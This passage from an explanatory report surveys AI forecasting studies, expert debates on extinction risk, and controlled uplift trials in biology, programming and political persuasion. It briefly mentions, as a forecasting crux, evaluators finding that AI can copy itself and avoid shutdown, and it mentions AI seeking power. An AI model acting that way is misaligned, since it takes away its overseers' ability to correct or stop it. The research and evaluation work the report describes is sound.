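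The institute claims only that comparing the two columns partly isolates the effect of rapid progress, because other events can affect both AI progress and the outcomes being forecast. A war that cut off the supply of advanced chips, for example, would slow AI down and also make other catastrophes more likely. The problem is clearer in the cybercrime answers. For 2026, a year nearly half over when the panel answered, the median expert expected losses of $25 billion if progress is slow through 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. Breakthroughs in 2028 can't increase thefts in 2026, so at least part of the $6 billion gap must come from what forecasters think the world is already like if it is heading for rapid progress.

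The tenth wave applied the same scenarios to AI's benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. American life expectancy in 2100 would be 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. Rapid progress would raise economic growth in advanced economies to 5% in 2050, from about 2% a year over the past two decades, but forecasters expected life satisfaction to barely increase.

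Someone deciding whether to slow AI down would need to weigh both sets of answers. Rapid progress adds four percentage points to the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Such a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, so the added risk amounts to at least 32 million expected deaths. If the number of lives saved from the three diseases rises steadily from zero in 2030 to 1.15 million a year in 2050, rapid progress saves about 12 million lives by then. This comparison leaves out all other diseases and the gains in income, and it uses the minimum death toll for a catastrophe. It also assumes that the speed of AI progress causes the differences between the scenarios. A law that slowed AI might not produce the panel's slow world, since experts may have imagined progress slowing because the technical problems proved hard.

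### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, contains the most detailed forecasts of longer-run effects on society. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average.

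Only 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. The economists who did were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, and two came from the group of well-known economists. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers by experience and region, but this changed the results little.

On average, the economists gave slow progress by 2030 a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. These are their median forecasts for the United States in 2050:

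| | Recent figure | Overall forecast | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

The economists expected AI to make the typical household richer and the country more unequal. They forecast 6% unemployment in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, compared with 5% overall. The unemployment rate understates how many people would be without work, because it excludes those who have given up looking, and the economists expected many more people to be outside the workforce.

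Growth of 3.5% would be high for a rich country but not unprecedented, since the American economy grew by about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973. AI experts expected 5.3% in the rapid scenario and superforecasters 4%. No group came near the 30% a year that some researchers have discussed. The reason economists gave most often for their forecasts was that new technologies spread slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity, and shortages of energy and chips could also slow AI's effect on growth. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey's prominent display of historical data may also have kept the forecasts close to past rates.

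The medians also don't show how unsure the economists were. In the rapid scenario, the median economist gave a 10% chance that growth in 2050 would be below 1% and a 10% chance that it would be above 7%. When Karger and colleagues pooled all the economists' forecasts, the combined forecast gave about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the workforce.

Karger and colleagues use the scenarios to estimate how many jobs AI would eliminate. With rapid progress, labour force participation falls by 7 percentage points from its early 2026 level of 62%. With slow progress it falls by 2.8 points, which they attribute mostly to an ageing population and other trends. The difference of 4.2 points is about 11 million of the 270 million people aged 16 and over, which they round to 10 million. They caution in a footnote that this isn't a clean causal estimate, because worlds with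 rapid and slow progress probably differ in other ways too. The abstract gives the 10 million figure without this caution.

### Disagreement about AI or about its effects

Two economists' growth forecasts can differ because they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is, or about how much it would raise growth. Suppose Ann expects growth of 3.2% and Ben 2.3%. They may agree that growth will be 5% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it isn't, but Ann gives rapid progress a 40% chance and Ben 10%. Or they may both give it a 20% chance and agree on 2% growth otherwise, but Ann thinks rapid progress would bring growth of 8% and Ben only 3.5%. Better forecasts of AI progress would settle the argument in the first case but would hardly help in the second.

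The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that most disagreement about AI and the economy is of the first kind. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the total variance in the economists' forecasts. For growth up to 2030 they found:

- each economist's own uncertainty: about 84%
- disagreement about what happens in a given scenario: 16.1%
- disagreement about which scenario will happen: 0.3%

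The economists' disagreement was therefore almost entirely about AI's effects. The same was true for workforce participation in 2050, where disagreement about effects made up 40% of the variance and disagreement about AI progress made up 0.2%.

The method somewhat understates disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios because they had asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for the overall forecast. Economists who disagree about whether AI progress will be slow or moderate therefore appear to disagree about economics. This probably matters little for growth up to 2030, since the median forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart.

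The 2050 results have a more serious weakness. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, and economists who agree about 2030 may have very different ideas of what AI will do in the following 20 years. The analysis counts those differences as disagreement about AI's effects. Cunningham could still be right about the long run, but the evidence for 2030 is against him.

### Which policies they favoured

Karger and colleagues also asked about six policies. They told participants to estimate each one's effect in isolation and to ignore the conditions under which a government might adopt it, which makes this a causal question. The economists expected small effects by 2030:

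- **Retraining for displaced workers** would add 0.1 points to yearly growth and 0.5 points to workforce participation. It had the most support among economists, at 72%.
- **More generous unemployment insurance** would change neither figure, but 62% supported it, some because they thought it would keep society stable.
- **A "Manhattan Project" for AI**, with federal spending of 0.4% of GDP a year, would do the most for growth. Support was 56%.
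- **A universal basic income** of $1,000 a month would leave growth unchanged and lower participation by 2 points. Among economists 37% supported it, compared with 48% of the public.
- **A federal job guarantee** would raise participation more than any other policy. Only 14% of economists supported it, compared with 57% of the public.

The sixth policy, a tax on heavy users of electricity for AI, would have no effect on either measure.

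The economists liked the job guarantee least although they expected it to raise participation the most, so they can't have based their preferences on these two outcomes. They may have been thinking of its cost or of how well the government would run it. Economists and the public also differ much more in their preferences than in their forecasts, and more accurate forecasts would probably not bring their preferences together.

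### Looking for questions that would change minds

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament still disagreed about extinction after months of argument. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive method called adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that both would accept. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

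Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. At the start, the median estimate was 0.10% among sceptics and 25% among worried participants. Eight weeks later, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six worried participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the political response to AI that spring rather than their opponents' arguments. Because the participants were chosen for their disagreement, the size of the gap does not show how divided experts are in general.

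Misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement between sceptics and worried participants. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants held video calls in pairs and each had to summarise the other's view. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments fairly accurately.

The main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's minds about the long-run risk. Nearly all had to be answerable by 2030. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, then chose four for about an hour's work each.

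For each question, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it was. The organisers worked out the third number, the chance of a catastrophe if the answer was no. If U is the catastrophe and C a yes, then

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + [1 − P(C)] × P(U if not C)

In one illustration, a worried participant gives a catastrophe a 25% chance and a reassuring event a 20% chance. If the event happens, the participant's estimate for the catastrophe falls to 6.2%. The estimate must rise to 29.7% if the event doesn't happen, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

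The same formula shows why it is so hard to find a question that will bring two people together. Suppose Ann puts the risk at 20% and Ben at 1%, and the question is whether testers will find by 2030 that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown:

| | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60% | 24% | 14% |
| Ben | 20% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Gap between them | | 21 points | 13.5 points |

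Ann and Ben's estimates of the risk, 20% and 1%, are 19 points apart. If the true chance of a yes is 40%, midway between their guesses, the gap will shrink to 16.5 points on average, because one of them is likely to be surprised. If both had put the chance of a yes at 40%, and their risk estimates still averaged 20% and 1%, the expected gap would have stayed at 19 points. A good crux therefore has to be something that matters to people and that they already disagree about.

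The best question the project found, close to this one, was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

They offer several explanations for this small effect. Events before 2030 may reveal little about the 70 years that follow, or the participants may have missed better questions. The sceptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate above 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The two sides may also have pictured different things when they read the same condition. If it said that an AI had resisted shutdown, a worried participant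 might imagine the AI defying a government, while a sceptic might imagine a harmless result that met the wording. The organisers didn't ask how people would react to several surprises at once, which might have a much larger effect than any one of them.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the two sides were waiting for different evidence. Worried participants would learn most from progress, or lack of it, in making AI systems do what people intend. Sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of AI seeking power, or new lethal technologies. Neither side would learn much from AI's economic effects over the next few years, or from many of the capabilities people usually argue about. Both would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds.

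The two sides' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people miserable within the next thousand years, and the median worried participant gave 40%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones.

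One reader of the institute's summary suggested that the worried side relies on long theoretical arguments because anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why the future will differ from the past. Another reader thought this was probably true, but replied that such an argument is probably weak if it fails to convince people with good forecasting records and little to lose by changing their minds. That is fair, though the sceptics earned their records mostly on short-range questions. People are also slow to change their minds in debates outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about a third of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted.

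One sceptic thought the disagreement mattered less than it seemed, because a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies calls for the same response as a 25% chance. This is true for any measure worth taking even at 1%. But the two sides still need to settle their disagreement before they can agree on measures with very large downsides, such as a long halt to AI development, which might be worth taking at 25% but not at 1%.

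## Controlled experiments on what AI enables people to do

Researchers can measure some quantities that experts have to guess at in forecasts and risk models. One is uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with AI than with ordinary resources such as the internet. In an uplift trial, researchers let some participants use AI and compare their results with those of participants who can't. Many of the best-known trials concern biology, because governments and AI companies consider biological weapons among the gravest dangers of advanced AI. Others have tested whether AI speeds up programmers or changes people's political opinions.

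Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that RAND applies it to any improvement in human performance, while the UK AI Security Institute reserves it for help with real-world harm. The word also suggests that AI always helps, but a trial can show that AI makes people worse at a task.

### How an uplift trial works

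Researchers randomly assign participants to a group with AI or a control group without it, because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated. The control group can use the internet, since people without a chatbot still have search engines, textbooks and videos. If the control group had none of these, the experiment would overstate how much AI helps, because it would count information that people could easily find without AI.

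Graders should be blinded, meaning they should not know which group a piece of work came from, since their expectations might affect the marks. Researchers can't blind the participants, because people can tell whether they are using a chatbot.

A careful team also pre-registers its trial by recording the main outcome and planned analysis before seeing any results. Suppose AI has no effect, and a team measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so a team that picked its main outcome afterwards could usually find a false effect to report.

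Researchers use the P value to guard against false alarms. In a trial of whether AI helps, it is the chance of a result at least as favourable to AI as the actual one if AI makes no difference. By convention, a result is "statistically significant" if P is below 0.05, though *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter limit of 0.005 for new claims about cause and effect. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will produce a significant result if AI has an effect of a given size. A trial with low power will often produce no significant result even when AI helps, so "no significant difference" may only mean the trial was too small.

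Keeping AI away from the control group is getting harder. Search engines increasingly include AI, as McCaslin and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks. Participants may also consult a chatbot at home or swap advice with people in the other group. All of this tends to make AI look less useful than it is.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

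The largest published laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use both AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants in both groups could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions.

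Participants worked alone on five tasks representing skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site used low-risk materials and a harmless virus, and kept the tasks separate so that together they did not produce anything dangerous. It gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions, and they could not ask anyone for help. The pre-registered main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

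When the trial began, the AI group could use any of the leading models from three companies, including OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They could also use GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 after their release in August. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could do rather than what the public could get from them. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

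Active Site blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and network. In the exit survey, four of the 76 admitted to using AI occasionally, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. Two couriers who took no part in the grading collected the samples, and staff mixed the samples from both groups before testing them. The team made a few changes along the way, such as lowering the pass mark for producing the virus after the trial had ended. It made that change before unblinding, when it did not yet know which group each result came from.

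These are the shares of each group that succeeded. The percentages for individual tasks come from a summary by Active Site, and the rest of the table comes from the paper:

| Task | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.752 |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 0.192 |
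| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 0.329 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 0.290 |

AI made no significant difference to the main outcome or to any single task. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where it also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in growing cells was significant (80% against 62.5%, P = 0.025). That result deserves some caution because people who stay to the end of a trial are no longer a purely random selection, and Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the extra chances of a false positive.

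The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. At 21 of these steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four. A calculation that accounted for the order of the steps gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

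### Why the trial could miss a moderate effect

The main result depends on the nine people who succeeded, four with AI and five without. With five successes in the control group, at least 13 people in the AI group would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant under the test Hong and colleagues used. If AI had doubled a novice's chance of success, from 6.6% to 13.2%, only about ten people in that group would have been expected to succeed, so a trial of this size would usually fail to detect a doubling.

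Hong and colleagues make the same point using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned for a difference that was much easier to detect. Pilot simulations suggested that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting that difference. A trial would need roughly 350 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

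The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI having cut the success rate by about three quarters, multiplied it by more than two and a half, or had any effect in between.

The trial is still good evidence that AI in mid-2025 did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory over eight weeks, but it is weak evidence about smaller effects. The interval runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9, well short of the 21.6-point gain that the pilot simulations had suggested. Experts and superforecasters had also expected a gain larger than 6.9 points.

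Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model allows each task to have its own effect but pulls unusual estimates towards the average, and it accounts for differences in participants' skill. It estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a fifth of novices would succeed without AI, these figures imply that about 28% would succeed with it, with a range of 15% to 52%. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after finding that few participants had succeeded, so it carries less weight than the pre-registered test.

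Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) argue that uplift trials shouldn't aim for statistical power. They think researchers should describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour instead of testing whether uplift occurred, since regulators do not currently need a yes or no answer. Their paper, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, describes a pilot trial with ten staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The AI group tended to do better, but with so few people the difference could easily have been luck. Detailed description can explain why AI helped or failed to help, but it can't show how large the effect is, which anyone weighing up the cost of a safeguard needs to know.

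A larger trial would be expensive, but not unreasonably so. One of the Active Site trial's organisers, writing for METR, puts its cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a benchmark of general laboratory biology, and $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. The organiser considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took four people more than a year of full-time work. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another AI model for participants to use would be cheap, but adding several hundred participants would presumably be expensive because each needs supervision and laboratory space.

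### Much larger gains on a screen

AI helps novices far more when they only have to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight benchmarks related to biosecurity. Most of the researchers were from SecureBio or Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those allowed to use AI could consult several leading models and compare the answers.

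The study's headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and a little over 17% with AI, or about 3.5 times as high. If accuracy with only the internet had been 50%, the same odds ratio would have meant 81% accuracy with AI, or only 1.6 times as high. Odds ratios and ratios of success rates are close when success is rare, but the difference between them grows as success becomes more common.

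On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without. Expert virologists had scored 22.2% without AI. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Still, people with almost no training in biology came close to or beat specialists on questions written to be hard for specialists.

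The study has some weaknesses as a trial. Ten participants without a science background answered most of the short questions, and they alternated between using AI and not using it rather than being randomly assigned. A few found some of the benchmark questions online. Zhang and colleagues also cannot rule out that people in the control condition used AI elsewhere, though participants had little reason to cheat because they earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. None of these problems is likely to explain a gain this large.

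AI did not help on one of the eight benchmarks, a long design task, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without it. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper for that task, so those without AI did not need to find it. Much of AI's value on the other benchmarks may therefore have come from finding the right information quickly.

### Why the two kinds of result differ

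Sampling error probably does not explain the gap between the two studies. The laboratory trial's estimate for a typical task was a 1.42-fold gain, with an upper limit of 2.62. The computer study's interval, converted from odds to success rates, runs from roughly 2.4 to 5.3, so the two intervals barely overlap.

The obvious explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Someone can have correct written instructions for keeping cells alive and still lack the skill to carry them out. In exit surveys, participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, presumably because it let them watch someone do the work.

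Novices may also not know what to ask a model, or may not notice when its answer is wrong. Benchmark questions are precise and use the right technical terms because experts wrote them. Even in the computer study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On LAB-Bench, the models scored 60.5% alone, while novices using them scored 42.2%.

In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the AI to examine, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. As the weeks went by, participants with AI thought it was less helpful than they had in the second week, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

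*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis from November 2026, suggests that the AI models themselves were part of the problem. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND studied participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task, in which participants had to make a plan on a computer before doing anything by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked.

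Twelve people succeeded at the task. They were 21% of the 56 participants but 41% of the 29 who had a good plan, so practical skill was a smaller barrier than it had seemed. The 41% may overstate how well the others would have done with a good plan, since people who plan well may also be better with their hands. But many participants failed at a step that requires no manual skill, where AI ought to be most useful. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they handle badly written questions better. The next trial could therefore find a larger effect even if novices have no more manual skill than before.

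### What AI companies have found

AI companies also run uplift trials and report them in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. The earliest trials found little uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists a 2024 OpenAI trial with 50 experts and 50 students. The trial found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild benefit, and the effect was not statistically significant.

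Later models produced larger gains. In 2025 Anthropic had small groups of novices write plans for a biological attack, and those using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. The ratio for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 was 1.70. The Opus 4 result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter safeguards. In a laboratory study with eight people, Anthropic found no evidence that AI helped, which fits the pattern of large gains in written tasks and small or undetectable ones in laboratory work.

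Anthropic has also tested biologists with PhDs. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that they scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with AI as without it. In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without, though graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

These ratios depend heavily on the starting score, so they don't establish that novices gain more than experts. A person who scores 0.37 without help cannot improve more than 2.7-fold, because the maximum score is 1. The biologists gained 27 points, a 1.7-fold increase, while the novices in the Scale AI and SecureBio study gained about 12 points, a 3.5-fold increase. Readers therefore need the scores both with and without AI to judge an uplift figure. If a policy set a limit at, say, a threefold gain, a model would exceed it much more easily with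 novices than with experts.

Company trials test new models quickly, sometimes before release. But the company chooses the task, the graders and the threshold for concern, and it has money at stake in the result. The samples are also often small. If independent researchers replicated even a few of these trials, their results would show how far outsiders can rely on the rest.

### Programmers who would not work without AI

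Trials can be informative with very few people if each person does many tasks. Fortune reports that for a trial in early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintain open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and change). METR randomly chose for each task whether the programmer could use AI. It could then compare each person's work with AI to the same person's work without it, which removes most of the effect of differences in skill.

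Bengio and colleagues cite a trial in which AI slowed programmers down. METR (2026) now puts the slowdown at about 20%, but according to O'Reilly, the programmers estimated afterwards that AI had made them roughly 20% faster. The result does not apply to all programming, because these programmers knew their projects extremely well and AI may help more with unfamiliar code.

In August 2025 METR began a new experiment with more developers and newer tools. Unexpectedly, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. O'Reilly reports that 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back tasks they were unwilling to do without it.

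Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time needed for four of them but makes no difference to the other six. AI would save 20% of the total time. If the programmer keeps those four tasks out of the experiment, the trial will show no time savings, even though the remaining tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI.

METR concluded in February 2026 that the new data from its follow-up was unreliable and probably understated AI's benefits. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns against posts that present the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost, which METR never claimed. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more (quoted in Birchtree, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026).

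The Next Web reports that METR published a survey in May 2026 instead of running another trial. A survey avoids the problem of developers refusing to work without AI, but it relies on their own impressions, and the first trial had shown how misleading those can be. Researchers could instead pay people more to give up AI, which might bring back some of the developers who refused, or randomly give some teams a new tool before others. Staggered access would measure only the benefit of the new tool over the old one, though that figure is more useful for many decisions.

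The same problem is likely to spread to other fields. Once people use AI for everything, a control group without it will no longer reflect ordinary life, and the few people willing to join one will be unusual.

### AI that changes political opinions

Experiments on persuasion can be far larger than laboratory trials because a conversation takes minutes and needs no equipment. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest ones, which the UK AI Security Institute contributed to. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK took part in three experiments covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers measured how much people's opinions shifted after conversations with an AI model that argued for a position.

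The researchers studied what makes AI persuasive. How developers trained a model after its initial training and how they instructed it mattered more than the model's size or whether it tailored messages to each voter, the two factors that worry many people. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. These are relative increases, so a 51% increase would raise an 8-point shift in opinion on a 100-point scale to about 12 points.

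The most persuasive approach was to fill the conversation with factual claims. The researchers checked more than 466,000 claims and found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. Someone could also train a smaller model to be more persuasive, which suggests a problem for regulators who focus only on the largest models.

Every participant in these experiments gives the researchers a measurement of opinion, so the experiments avoid the Active Site trial's problem with rare successes, where only nine of 153 novices completed the core tasks. The greater uncertainty is what the measurements mean outside the experiment. Participants had agreed to a conversation about politics, but many voters would leave such a conversation or never start one. A change in opinion may also not change a vote. The results are therefore good evidence about which methods make AI more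 persuasive, but they cannot show how many votes AI would change in an election.

### From a trial to an estimate of risk

Since no trial can observe a catastrophe, researchers have to use trial results to estimate how much AI changes the probability of one step in a risk model. If AI multiplies that probability by 1.42 and nothing else changes, the expected yearly damage also rises by 42%. With the Active Site trial's interval of 0.74 to 2.62, the change could range from a 26% fall to a 162% rise. The trial also does not show whether AI would lead more people to attempt an attack.

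Such models can underestimate overall success if they multiply the success rates of separate steps. In Active Site's control group, 55% succeeded at growing cells, 18% at assembling DNA and 12% at producing the virus. Multiplying these rates gives 1.2%, but 6.6% completed all three tasks. People who were good at one task tended to be good at the others, and Active Site let participants attempt the virus task only after they had succeeded with the cells. Trials that test each step on different people would miss this link between tasks.

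The choice of participants further limits the conclusions. Novices matter because there are so many of them, but people with scientific training need less help to do serious harm and can more easily spot a model's mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that uplift may depend on how much users already know. The company trials suggest that trained biologists benefit on written tasks. A laboratory trial with experts would be more informative, but the organiser writing for METR expects it to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and the research would need stricter oversight. No trial can recruit terrorists, whose motivation and patience may differ from those of paid students.

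A trial can also underestimate or overestimate what would happen outside it. Someone planning an attack might spend months learning to use AI well, or use software that others have built around a model. Active Site's participants could do neither in their eight weeks. On the other hand, Active Site gave them a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and simplified some of the tasks. A real novice would have to obtain the laboratory and materials without attracting attention. Nobody knows which of these differences matters more.

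The results also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues published theirs six months after the trial ended, when three of the companies' newer models had overtaken some of those the participants used. Repeated trials with the same tasks would show how fast the effect is growing, but they might still miss a different route to harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes systems that can plan and carry out physical experiments on their own. If such systems became widely available, a novice's lack of manual skill would matter much less.

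Trials could do more to help governments choose between measures. So far they have mostly compared people who have AI with people who don't, which helps estimate the risk but not r, the fraction of that risk a safeguard removes. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants using AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. That is worrying, but without a group using the same models with safeguards off, it does not show how much the safeguards reduced people's success. A trial could give one group a model with its safeguards on, a second group the same model with them off, and a third only the internet. If 10% succeeded with the internet, 30% with the unprotected model and 15% with the protected one, the safeguards would have cut the uplift from 20 percentage points to 5, a reduction of three quarters.

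## How forecasts have compared with outcomes

Researchers cannot yet score forecasts of human extinction by 2100. But many of the forecasters who made them also answered questions about the near future, and researchers can now compare some of those answers with what happened.

### The first results from the 2022 tournament

*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a September 2025 review by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament. The institute presumably reaches 172 by counting each date in the original 59 questions separately. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems achieved on four tests. Three are benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The fourth is the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading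 contest for school students, where AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU benchmark score (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY benchmark score (reading) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treating each group as a single forecaster, the Brier scores for the Olympiad question are:

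- Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955
- Experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

Both scores are close to 1, the worst possible. The experts did somewhat better, but both groups had nearly ruled out something that happened within three years. Both groups erred in the same direction on all four AI results. These errors are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent errors would be, because anyone who underestimated the general improvement in language models was likely to be wrong about all four.

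Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 320,000 tonnes a year and experts expected 600,000, but the machines captured about 10,000.

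Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both AI and climate technology, which made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups did about equally well. The institute's full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, also found that both groups did much better than educated members of the public. The typical member of the public would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile among tournament participants.

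Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing will change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits both rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. Weak evidence suggests the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. A government that wants to know next year's benchmark scores should therefore look at the trend before paying for a panel of forecasters. Trends don't help with forecasting a first catastrophe, because there are no earlier data points to extend.

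### Whether short-run accuracy shows whom to believe

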